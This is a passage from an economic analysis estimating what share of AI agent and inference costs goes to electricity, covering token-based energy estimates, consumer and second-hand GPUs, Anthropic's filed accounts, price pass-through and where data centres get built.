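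These estimates rest on less evidence than they appear to. Couch starts from an Epoch AI estimate that a query with a 100,000-token prompt uses 40 Wh. He then assumes that each kind of token uses energy in proportion to its price, so compared with a fresh input token, a cached token (one read back from storage) takes a tenth of the energy and an output token takes five times as much. This gives 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens, 39 for cached tokens and 1,950 for output. Every dollar spent on Claude Opus 4.5 then corresponds to 78 Wh, or 0.65 cents of electricity, whatever the agent was doing. Couch reports typical days of 1,300 Wh and $15 to $20 of tokens, but the 0.6% energy share they imply simply follows from his starting assumption.

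Hausfather compared three conversion methods and got 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, but two of the three (Couch's factors and a tool called claude-carbon) infer energy from prices. Bahi's database takes its 150 Wh for an agent task from Hausfather alone, so it isn't independent evidence. The one rough outside check comes from Josh You, who wrote the Epoch AI estimate. He scaled Couch's energy per dollar up to Anthropic's revenue at the time and got about 85 megawatts, close to the minimum of 80 he had estimated from the company's data-centre capacity. Couch's energy per dollar is therefore unlikely to be ten times too high, though the true figure could be a few times larger.

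### The cost of rereading

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, calculate energy use from the physics of the chips. Their data cover 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens from ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. Cached context made up 94.8% of the tokens and the model's output under 0.4%, so the model read about 260 cached tokens for each one it wrote.

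Even with caching, the model has to read the stored results for the whole context to generate each new token, so the energy for these reads depends on context length multiplied by output length. Anthropic, however, charges for every cached token in each call, no matter how much the model writes. A call that rereads 150,000 tokens to write a 40-word command costs nearly as much as one that rereads them to write a page, but uses far less electricity.

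The team's central estimate for the whole workload is 248 kilowatt-hours, and its own range runs from 105 to 585. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that ignores input tokens, gives 10. Reading the stored context accounts for about 90% of the team's estimate and is the least certain part, because the team calibrated its model on open models answering 500-token prompts, while the contexts here are hundreds of times longer. The team thinks its figures lie towards the high end of the plausible range.

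In their typical call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 153,355 cached tokens and 804 fresh ones and wrote 389. The calculation below estimates the price of a whole task from twelve such calls, the average number that each of Hausfather's prompts triggered. It uses January 2026 prices for Sonnet 4.5, the previous version.

| Tokens in a 12-call task | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input, stored for reuse | 9,648 | $3.75 | 3.6 cents |
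| Cached context, reread | 1,840,260 | $0.30 | 55.2 cents |
| Output | 4,668 | $15.00 | 7.0 cents |
| Total | 1,854,576 | | 65.8 cents |

Vartziotis and colleagues estimate 11.5 Wh for the typical call, including the building's overhead. At that rate, a twelve-call task uses 138 Wh, which costs 1.2 cents, or 1.7% of the bill. If rereading the context took no energy, the task would use 8 Wh and electricity would be 0.1% of the bill. If the chip reprocessed the entire context at every call, the task would use 361 Wh, which would cost 3 cents, or 4.6% of the bill. Doubling the price of electricity would add about a cent to a 66-cent task if the seller passed on the full increase.

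The typical call is smaller than the average one. At the same prices, the tokens in the full ten-week record would cost about $520, and the electricity would cost $21 by the central estimate, or 4% of the token cost. At the top of the team's range, electricity would still be under 10%. These shares are approximate because the engineer used seven models, some more expensive than Sonnet and some cheaper.

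The next table puts the estimates side by side, all at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Unit of work | Electricity | Cost in cents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.002 | Google's measurement, whole facility |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | 0.005 | Ostrovsky's estimate, with a share of model development |
| Failed coding task, small model on consumer hardware | 3.0 Wh | 0.03 | *AgentStop* |
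| Median Claude Code session | 41 Wh | 0.3 | Couch, from token counts |
| One prompt to Claude Code, heavy user | 150 Wh (60–290) | 1.3 (0.5–2.4) | The Climate Brink, from token counts |
| Average task in a ten-week record | 330 Wh (140–780) | 2.8 (1.2–6.5) | Vartziotis and colleagues, physical model |
| A programmer's working day with agents | 1,300 Wh | 11 | Couch, from token counts |

How people use agents explains much of the variation in their measured electricity use. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the context reread per call grew fivefold over a session because each new task included the history of earlier ones. They calculate that starting every task in a fresh session would have cut electricity use by about 60%. That is an upper limit, since an agent without its history sometimes has to find the same information again.

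### Home graphics cards

Someone who runs an open model at home pays for the graphics card and the electricity but not for a provider's profit margin or data center, so electricity should be a larger share of the cost. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested three of Nvidia's current gaming cards, costing from $500 to $2,000, with open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. They rented the cards through an online marketplace and read the power draw from the cards' own sensors, so their measurements exclude the power used by the rest of the computer.

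The electricity used per million output tokens varied about 90-fold with the kind of work. Running an 8-billion-parameter model, the RTX 5090, the most expensive card in the study, used 12.6 Wh when it answered many short requests at once and 1,146 Wh when each request came with 32,000 tokens of documents. At the study's price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity cost 0.15 cents and 14 cents. In a test meant to resemble agents, with 2,000-token prompts and frequent switching between specialised versions of the model, the card used 54 Wh, which cost 0.6 cents.

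Knoop and Holtmann put the usual cost of electricity at $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, and the full cost, with the graphics card written off over two years, at $0.02 to $0.09. Electricity is about 45% of the full cost at the top of both ranges and 5% at the bottom. It makes up roughly half the cost only for long documents.

Comparing each card's price with the price of the electricity it would use in two years of continuous running shows electricity's share of the cost more directly. The power draws below come from the tests with 8,000-token prompts, and 40 cents per kilowatt-hour is the highest European business rate that Knoop and Holtmann mention.

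| Card | Price | Power draw | Two years' electricity at 12 cents | Energy share at 12 cents | Energy share at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | $500 | 124 W | $261 | 34% | 63% |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $900 | 208 W | $437 | 33% | 62% |
| RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 353 W | $742 | 27% | 55% |

Gaming cards cost $4,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt they draw, against about $26,000 for the data-centre equipment in Epoch AI's model, which explains most of the difference in energy's share of total cost. But machines in homes and small offices usually don't run continuously. An RTX 5090 in use a tenth of the time consumes about $74 of electricity in two years, which is under 4% of the total cost if its idle power is negligible.

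### Discarded data-centre chips

Electricity is a larger share of the total cost when the hardware is cheap. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2018 at $10,000. By March 2026 a V100 cost about $60 if bought in bulk. They also bought the processors, motherboards and network cards second-hand, and the whole system would cost about $22,000 at 2026 prices. Over a year of use it broke down 58 times, and only eight of those breakdowns required a replacement part.

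A V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a model of 70 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues wrote software that spreads the model's layers over as many as 80 cards and passes work from one card to the next. The cluster produced 1,512 tokens a second, 4% of the output of a new server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. The next table gives their costs per million tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, with the hardware written off over three years.

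| Hardware | Purchase price | Tokens per second | Electricity, Chinese price | Total, Chinese price | Total, US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 (new) | $600,000 | 37,045 | 0.17 cents | 17 cents | 18 cents |
| 8 × H100 (second-hand) | $148,000 | 19,885 | 0.22 cents | 8 cents | 9 cents |
| 8 × A100 (second-hand) | $46,400 | 8,642 | 0.41 cents | 6 cents | 7 cents |
| 128 × V100 (second-hand) | $7,680 | 1,512 | 7 cents | 12 cents | 26 cents |

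At the American price, electricity accounts for 20 of the V100s' 26 cents per million tokens, or 77%. That overstates the share, because the $7,680 hardware price covers only the cards. With the full $22,000 system, hardware comes to about 15 cents, and electricity falls to 57% of a 35-cent total. However, the reported electricity cost is probably too low, which would understate the share. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, it implies a draw of about 100 watts per card, while Nvidia rates the V100 at 300 watts. Cards in a long chain draw less while they wait, but 100 watts leaves little for the processors, fans and cooling. A reasonable estimate of electricity's share is between half and four-fifths.

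The American electricity price is nearly three times the Chinese one. Moving from the Chinese price to the American one raises the B200 server's total cost by only a cent but more than doubles the V100 cluster's, so the older V100 cards cost less than the new server in China and more in the United States.

A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, fits on four V100s. In a test where the chips mostly read long prompts, these old cards were cheaper than every newer machine at every electricity price that Cao and colleagues tried. But on ordinary chat transcripts, the V100s ran at a tenth of that speed. If they drew the same power, electricity per token would cost ten times as much and most of the advantage would disappear.

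### When to switch an old chip off

Whether to keep a chip on depends on its marginal running cost, not on its purchase price. Nvidia's server with eight H200 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. With Epoch AI's PUE of 1.14 and its electricity price, the power for one chip-hour costs:

> 1.275 kW × 1.14 × 8.34 cents = 12 cents

The A800 calculation in *Beyond Benchmarks* included about 6 cents an hour for upkeep. If an H200 needs the same, its owner gains by running it whenever someone will pay more than about 18 cents an hour. Cloud companies in that comparison charged at least $2.82 an hour for a chip of an older generation, so rents would have to fall by more than 90% before electricity made the owner stop. The threshold is lower for a single hour when the chip would otherwise be idle, because an idle server drawing a fifth of full power already uses more than 2 of the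 12 cents that electricity costs per hour at full power.

Rents do fall in the long run as better chips arrive, and the price of power then helps determine when a chip stops being worth running. At 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Houston price in the earlier comparison, an H200 uses 8 cents of power an hour and must rent for at least 14 cents an hour to cover power and upkeep. At southeastern California's 18.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it must rent for at least 33 cents. If rents fell by 30% a year (an invented but not extreme rate), the chip in Houston would stay profitable about two years and five months longer than the one in California. At the same rate of decline, halving the 8.34-cent power price would extend a chip's life by a little over a year.

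Resale prices reflect the same pressure, since buyers will pay little for a machine when most of its revenue goes to electricity. Cao and colleagues found that the A100, which Nvidia launched at $12,000 in 2020, still sold for $1,900 in March 2026, while the V100, two years older, had lost 99.4% of its launch price. Even at 100 watts, the electricity to run a V100 for ten months costs more than its $60 resale price.

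Their costs for the 70-billion-parameter model also allow an estimate of the electricity price at which replacing each old chip becomes worthwhile. A new B200 server has to recover about 17 cents of purchase cost per million tokens, which the owner of an old chip has already paid or written off. Keeping the old chip is cheaper as long as its extra electricity costs less than those 17 cents. For the V100s, the extra electricity costs about 19.5 cents at the American price, so replacing them is slightly cheaper, but keeping them would be cheaper if the electricity price were 12% lower. For the A100s, it costs only 0.7 cents, so electricity would have to cost about 25 times as much before it paid to replace them with B200s.

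This leaves out upkeep and assumes that the owner has enough power for both machines. Where power is limited, the calculation changes. *Position* puts the limit on output as a formula:

> tokens per second = the smaller of (computing speed ÷ computing per token) and (power ÷ energy per token), × utilisation

If power limits output, an old chip uses electricity that a better one could have used. A V100 needs about 40 times as much electricity per token as a B200 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so an owner with a fixed power supply could get about 40 times the output by replacing V100s with B200s. The true cost of keeping the old card is then the earnings the newer chip would have brought in, which can far exceed the electricity bill. Cheap power therefore keeps old chips running only where it is also plentiful. At a site already using its full grid connection, even an A100 may need replacing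 while it still earns many times the cost of its electricity.

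## Company accounts, margins and the price users pay

For the coding work that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, electricity came to roughly 2% to 4% of the bill at list prices. That result depends on outsiders' estimates of energy per token. Company accounts offer a check that avoids those estimates, since they show what share of revenue a model developer spends on computing. The cost of owning a data centre then limits how much of that spending can go to electricity.

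### The model developer

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies file before they first sell shares to the public, gave outsiders their first good look at the finances of a company that sells agents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent about 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar customers paid.

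The share of Anthropic's revenue that goes to computing changes quickly. Early in 2025 the company earned only about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing (Lorica (2026), *Anthropic's IPO*). In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, on revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion (Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The research firm Sacra puts the third-quarter figure at $1.72. Computing thus took 48 cents of each dollar customers paid in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third.

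All these totals include the cost of training new models, so they overstate what it costs to run an agent. Analysts at SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese report on their discussion of the filing. On that estimate, serving customers costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue. They also give a "compute margin" of 41%, which would put computing costs at 59 cents per dollar, close to the third-quarter total.

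One more agent task costs Anthropic roughly 15 cents, but customers have to cover 58 cents if the company is to keep training new models.

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company does not disclose what it pays the three providers. Anthropic also gives no token volumes or cost per token. Outsiders therefore can't check the analysts' 85% estimate against an audited figure.

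### The cloud company and the chip seller

Anthropic has mostly rented its computing from cloud companies, so the rent it pays covers the owners' costs plus any profit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips need just over 200 megawatts of computing capacity, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server and network. One gigawatt therefore supports about 500,000 GPUs. If that gigawatt costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, as in Epoch AI's model, each GPU costs about $1.94 an hour, including 13.5 cents for electricity.

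Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a 100-megawatt site to earn nearly $200 million a month. Spread over 50,000 GPUs and 730 hours, that comes to a rent of about $5.50 per GPU-hour, nearly three times the owner's cost. The difference isn't all profit, since it also has to pay for sales and support, and rents fall as a chip ages while the owner's yearly payments stay the same.

Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs, which on these figures would rent for about $11 an hour and use twice as much electricity as one GPU. Dividing one GPU's electricity cost by the module's rent would give half the correct share.

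Much of what the cloud company spends goes to chip sellers. Tully puts GPUs and related equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. In Epoch AI's model, servers and network make up nearly three-quarters of the yearly cost, or about $6.2 billion per gigawatt. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, a 56% margin, according to Xinhua. If Nvidia earned that margin on the full $6.2 billion, its profit would be about $3.5 billion per gigawatt per year, six times the electricity bill. Its actual profit is lower, because the $6.2 billion includes financing and equipment from other firms. Anthropic also runs models on Google's and Amazon's own chips, and those companies don't publish a margin on them.

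### One dollar, followed to the power company

The split below combines these layers, in cents per customer dollar. It counts Anthropic's computing in two ways (serving customers only, or everything including training, at the third-quarter rate) and assumes Anthropic pays either the market rent of $5.50 or a rent that only just covers the owner's cost.

| Who receives the money | Serving only, market rent | Serving only, owner's cost | All computing, market rent | All computing, owner's cost |
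|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for everything else | 85 | 85 | 42 | 42 |
| Cloud company, above its cost | 9.7 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Chips, servers and network | 3.9 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 42.3 |
| Building and smaller costs | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Electricity accounts for 0.4 to 4 cents. The two middle estimates, 1.0 and 1.4 cents, are the most plausible, because a company that buys as much computing as Anthropic probably has long contracts below the market rent, but nobody rents out chips at cost.

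SemiAnalysis's figures allow a second check that doesn't rely on rents. According to 许, Anthropic's revenue from inference alone has risen from about $16 million per megawatt last year to more than $60 million. With Epoch AI's inputs, powering a megawatt of computing equipment costs about $590,000 a year. Electricity therefore cost nearly 4 cents per dollar of inference revenue last year and costs about 1 cent now. If the megawatts refer to the whole building running at full power, the current figure is 1.2 cents.

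An 85% margin on $60 million of revenue also implies that a megawatt costs Anthropic about $9 million a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million for the owner. This supports the "owner's cost" columns over the market-rent ones, but only weakly, because the revenue and the margin come from the same analysts and Anthropic's mix of chips differs from the one in the model.

*Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that corporate users who use Claude only for office work, without Claude Code, spend less than $75 a month each, while the top 5% of users spend about $1,500. Between $6 and $60 of that $1,500 pays for electricity, probably $15 to $20.

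### Quiggin's 25%

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026) in *AI Electricity use*, used a much higher figure, assuming that electricity was 25% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025. Cost of revenue is what a company spends directly on serving its customers. For OpenAI it was about $8 billion, mostly for data centres. A quarter of that is $2 billion, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour buys 20 terawatt-hours, about 0.5% of American electricity demand.

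The 25% is a share of OpenAI's costs, and electricity's share of what users pay is smaller. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, so $2 billion of electricity would be 15 cents of each dollar users paid.

Even as a share of cost, 25% looks about three times too high. At Quiggin's price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre would cost $8.6 billion a year and use 7.1 terawatt-hours. OpenAI's $8 billion would pay for just over 0.9 gigawatts and 6.6 terawatt-hours, even if Microsoft, which received about 81% of the money, made no profit. Using 20 terawatt-hours would take 2.8 gigawatts of computing and cost $24 billion.

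OpenAI's older chips cost less to own, which would raise electricity's share of costs somewhat, but probably not to 25%. Correcting the 25% assumption supports Quiggin's argument that present AI use needs little electricity.

One reader of Quiggin's post thought energy's share should be "well over 50%", because it was hard to see what else a computing bill would cover. Quiggin replied that the other big cost was Nvidia's chips, which don't last long, followed by the buildings.

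Counting training costs changes the result for a company that spends more than it earns. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft. If nearly all of Microsoft's share paid for computing, and electricity was 7% of the computing cost, then electricity cost about 9 cents for each dollar OpenAI earned. Investors, rather than users, covered much of that cost.

### What rents imply

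Anyone who runs an open model on rented hardware pays the chip's rental price without a model developer's margin on top. The next table compares four hourly prices for one GB200 GPU. Electricity costs 13.5 cents an hour at Epoch AI's average load and 19 cents at full power.

| Basis of the price | Price per GPU-hour | Energy share, average load | Energy share, full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost, from Epoch AI | $1.94 | 7% | 10% |
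| Anthropic's contract with Nscale, if it lasts five years | $4.57 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| New 100-megawatt site, from Phillips-Robins and colleagues | $5.50 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest yearly rack rent in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | $10.46 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis puts the price of Anthropic's recent deal with Nscale, a data-centre company, at about $100 billion per gigawatt. The five-year term is an assumption. If the contract ran for ten years at the same total price, the annual price would halve and energy's share of it would double to about 6%.

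At market prices, electricity is 1% to 4% of a GPU's rent. With the GPU at full power, that share would reach 10% only if the rent fell to $1.90 an hour, roughly what the chip costs to own. At the 27 cents per kilowatt-hour that Newkirk and colleagues calculated for an off-grid solar site, a GPU uses 44 cents of electricity an hour, or 8% of a $5.50 rent. The renter may not pay more, though, because an owner with off-grid power has to compete with owners on the grid.

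### Whether a change in the power price reaches the user

How much of an increase in energy costs reaches users depends on how the seller sets its prices. Suppose the price of power doubled, adding 1.2 cents to the cost of the 66-cent coding task priced earlier. In a fully competitive market, the task's price would rise by 1.2 cents. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve would raise it by only 0.6 cents, because a larger increase would lose too many customers. If chip capacity already limited sales, the price wouldn't change, because it would already be at the level where demand matched capacity.

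Prices rise most when a seller keeps its gross margin at a fixed percentage. With an 85% margin, each cent of extra cost adds 6.7 cents to the price, so the 66-cent task would go up by 8 cents, or 12%. This is an objection to estimates that conclude from electricity's small share of the bill that doubling its price barely matters. Those estimates assume that sellers raise prices only by the amount of the extra cost.

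According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue per dollar of computing rose fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. This is evidence that the company does not set prices by adding a fixed percentage to its costs.

The third quarter of 2026 gives a more direct test, because computing suddenly became more expensive. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% while its revenue rose 47%, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Costs rose mainly because of $5 billion of short-term computing, about half the quarter's total, which cost far more than computing under Anthropic's long-term contracts. A $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss, partly because of a separate $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable gifts. Anthropic absorbed at least some of the extra computing cost that quarter.

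The price of electricity would have had to rise to between four and nine times its old level to raise computing, on its own, from 48 to 58 cents of each dollar customers pay. The multiple is four if Anthropic pays only the cost of owning its chips, and nine if it pays market rent for them.

The premium on short-term computing also shows that customers who needed chips immediately were setting rents by bidding for the few that were free. The price of power can't explain the premium, because a chip uses the same electricity whether a customer books it for a month or for five years.

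Contracts further slow the pass-through of energy costs. Anthropic typically commits to computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Unless a contract lets the cloud company adjust for energy costs, a rise in its power bill reduces its margin until the next contract.

Anthropic may be becoming more directly exposed to power prices. It has signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, and Tully describes a "hybrid" approach in which it buys chips for data centres that other companies operate. Operators that house a customer's machines often charge separately for the power those machines use. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would pay any increase in power prices quickly and in full, though the increase would be small compared with the cost of the chips, and Anthropic would still decide whether to raise its own prices.

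Token prices have fallen too fast for electricity to explain much of the change. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) collects estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 a year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024. If electricity became free and sellers passed on the whole 7% saving, prices would fall by as much as they do in about eleven days at that rate.

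Agent users keep moving to better models, so the price of a fixed capability doesn't quite match what they pay. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. Even so, Anthropic says in its filing that each release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%, Armstrong reports. That is several times what a user would save if electricity were free.

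### Altman's convergence claim

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence would eventually cost little more than the electricity it uses, as the production of data centres becomes automated. An agent's work now costs its user about a hundred times as much as the electricity. The prediction will come true only if the other costs fall much faster than the cost of electricity per unit of computing, or if electricity becomes much more expensive.

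The first condition can be written as a formula. Let p be the yearly gain in computing per dollar of equipment and building, and e the yearly gain in computing per kilowatt-hour. With a steady power price:

> electricity ÷ other costs after t years = (electricity ÷ other costs today) × [(1 + p) ÷ (1 + e)]^t

Electricity's share of the owner's cost falls when computing per kilowatt-hour improves faster than computing per dollar. Recent chip generations have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, while the computing a dollar buys has grown roughly 30% a year. If those trends continue, electricity will become a smaller part of the owner's cost, which will move away from Altman's prediction.

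| Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Energy share of owner's cost now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 60% | 7% | 13% | 22% |
| 100% | 7% | 31% | 73% |

Every row uses a 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency. Electricity would reach half of the owner's cost in about 19 years if computing per dollar improved by 60% a year, and in about seven if it doubled every year. Better software doesn't raise electricity's share, because a program that needs half the chip time also needs about half the electricity.

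Chip prices could fall faster than the trend if Nvidia lost its pricing power. This would affect prices more than any likely change in manufacturing, because so much of the price is profit. The next table starts from Epoch AI's data centre and removes costs one at a time. It applies Nvidia's margin to all $6.2 billion of server and network costs, so it somewhat overstates the savings in the margin rows.

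| Change | Owner's cost per gigawatt, $ billion a year | Energy share |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 8.5 | 7% |
| Equipment sold without Nvidia's 56% net profit | 5.0 | 12% |
| Equipment sold for a quarter of today's price | 3.9 | 15% |
| Equipment free | 2.3 | 26% |
| Equipment free, building and other costs halved | 1.4 | 41% |

Even with free chips, electricity is only a quarter of the cost, because the building, its electrical gear and its cooling cost more each year than the electricity. Those costs depend mostly on how many kilowatts the site can supply, so more efficient chips reduce them and the electricity bill by about the same proportion. Altman's claim therefore depends on his condition that machines build the data centres. But cheap robots might also build power stations, which would lower the price of electricity too.

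The price of agent work can fall a long way before energy prices matter. About 1 cent of each dollar users pay for it today goes to electricity. If competition removed the developer's 85% margin, the same work would cost 15 cents. Without Nvidia's profit as well, it would cost about 9 cents, and if the chips were free, about 4 cents. That would be a 96% drop with no change in the cost of power, and the price would still be four times the cost of the electricity.

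Nicolas agrees with critics of AI companies that competition pushes the price of a given capability towards its marginal cost, but argues that the companies can still profit by staying ahead. The leading developers have managed this so far. Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt nearly quadrupled in a year, so its customers now pay more for each kilowatt-hour the chips use, and prices are moving away from marginal cost.

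A glut of chips could bring token prices close to the cost of electricity much sooner. Tully counts $630 billion of computing deals in Anthropic's filing, and the company can't cancel about 70% of them. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with an airline that leases planes and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. If demand fell short, companies in that position would sell computing for anything above its marginal running cost, which for a GB200 at full power is about 19 cents of electricity an hour, plus upkeep. Nobody would buy new chips at those prices, so once the old ones wore out or demand recovered, prices would have to rise enough to pay for hardware again.

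## What data-centre builders do where power is cheap, dear or slow to arrive

If electricity is about 7% of what an AI data centre costs its owner, we would expect builders to accept more expensive power in return for almost any advantage worth more than a few per cent of the project's cost. We can test this by looking at where they build and how much they pay to start sooner. Power prices differ several-fold between countries, and in 2026 a war in the Gulf raised them in much of Europe and Asia while American prices barely moved.

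### Cheap power and where the data centres are

American cloud companies have been planning very large data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but cheap energy does not seem to be the reason. GovAI estimated that a 100-megawatt site would cost about the same there as in the United States, where energy was cheaper. The United States also had a more favourable climate and an established data-centre industry, while the UAE had lower construction costs and fewer permitting delays. The estimates are provisional, because nobody had yet built a site that size in the UAE, and the model leaves out the wait for a grid connection.

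If the totals are roughly right, the companies have other reasons to build there. GovAI suggests subsidies, hopes of lower costs later, business deals that come with the investment, or a hedge against American delays. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) adds that Gulf funds are big investors in AI, and a data centre there helps a company stay close to them.

Combining figures from the consultancy McKinsey and Epoch AI, an AI data centre with its servers and network costs about 17% more in London than in eastern China, and electricity accounts for roughly 10 points of that difference. McKinsey modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in five places, where the cost per megawatt-hour used ranged from about $200 in eastern China to nearly $380 in London. Electricity, which cost 1.9 times as much in London, explained almost 60% of the gap. Electricity looks far more important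 in that analysis because McKinsey modelled a landlord who supplies the building and the power while tenants bring their own chips. Epoch AI's figure of $6.2 billion a year for a gigawatt of servers and network adds about $870 per megawatt-hour at any site.

Ten per cent is still a lot to give up, but builders keep building in London. Britain had 2.2 gigawatts of large data centres in 2025, against 0.8 in Sweden, which has cheaper power and colder air. McKinsey attributes this to London's fibre, customers and existing hubs. But Britain has more than six times Sweden's population, so Sweden hosts over twice as much capacity per head, and cheap power may well be part of the reason.

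American sites are weaker evidence of builders' motives, because places with cheap power also tend to supply it quickly. Power in Houston costs less than a third of what it costs in southeastern California, but builders can also get it quickly in Texas. The operator of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene applied on 11 January 2025 for a permit to run ten gas turbines, and the state granted it eleven days later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

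### China's cheap power and scarce chips

China is the clearest case of a country with plenty of electricity but too few good chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of a 400-megawatt data centre over three years in China and in the United States. It assumes an average load of 60% and average industrial electricity prices of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States. The Chinese site can use either Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Chinese chips, or Nvidia's H200, which the American government had recently agreed to let China buy.

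| Three-year cost, $ billion | US, Nvidia GB200 | China, Huawei CloudMatrix | China, Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Hardware | 5.6 | 4.2 | 13.8 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Staff | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 10.4 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| Energy share of total | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Computing speed per $ million, petaFLOPS | 24 | 18 | 14 |

China's cheaper power saves about $250 million, while cheaper construction saves $1.6 billion. Free electricity would lift the Huawei site only from 18 to 19 petaFLOPS (million billion calculations a second) per million dollars. ChinaTalk concludes that H200 chips would give China about as much computing per dollar as America, but its own figures don't support that. They also probably overstate electricity's share of the cost, since they imply that an American site costs about $26 billion per gigawatt, below the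 $35–60 billion that brokers and Nvidia quote.

In late 2025, Chinese local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that use domestic chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were facing higher power costs after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) reports that several technology companies had complained to regulators.

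ChinaTalk's figures show why the companies were complaining. Huawei's CloudMatrix draws about 600 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's NVL72 rack, and does a little over twice the work, so each calculation takes about 1.9 times as much electricity. At the Chinese price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a CloudMatrix owner pays as much for electricity per calculation as an NVL72 owner would at 11.6 cents. The American average is 9 cents, so the CloudMatrix's lower efficiency more than cancels China's price advantage. Halving the Chinese price to 3 cents lowers the equivalent price to 5.8 cents, slightly less than an NVL72 owner would pay in China at the full price.

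The subsidy cancels out the extra running cost of domestic chips, but that extra cost was small compared with the cost of the chips. Half the Huawei site's power bill is about $175 million, or 2.5% of the site's three-year cost.

A subsidy also can't fix a shortage of chips. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei depends on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory chips, that many Chinese data centres stand idle, and that Tencent cut its capital spending by a quarter because it couldn't get chips. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, but it probably made only 1–4% as much AI computing power in 2025, according to figures collected by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. China hosts about 14% of the world's advanced AI computing, and the United States hosts about three-quarters.

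The subsidy may help indirectly, by giving Huawei more customers and so more reason to expand. Trivium China expects building to accelerate sharply once chip supply improves, and it may be right. American export controls are one reason supply hasn't improved yet.

### What a year's delay costs

In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed public model of where to build data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the "life cycle value" of a 100-megawatt site with GB200 chips in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. They add up twelve years of revenue, subtract the costs of building, chips, power, staff and taxes, and discount future money by about 6% a year, then add an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. They average the results for an owner who waits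 for a grid connection and one who runs the site on gas generators until the connection arrives.

An American site comes out at about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that each change would remove.

| Change | Value lost, $ million | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 | 9% |
| One-year delay | 543 | 5% |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 | 4% |
| Six-month delay | 353 | 4% |
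| Electricity price rises by half | 221 | 2% |
| Three-month delay | 178 | 2% |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | 168 | 2% |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 | 1% |
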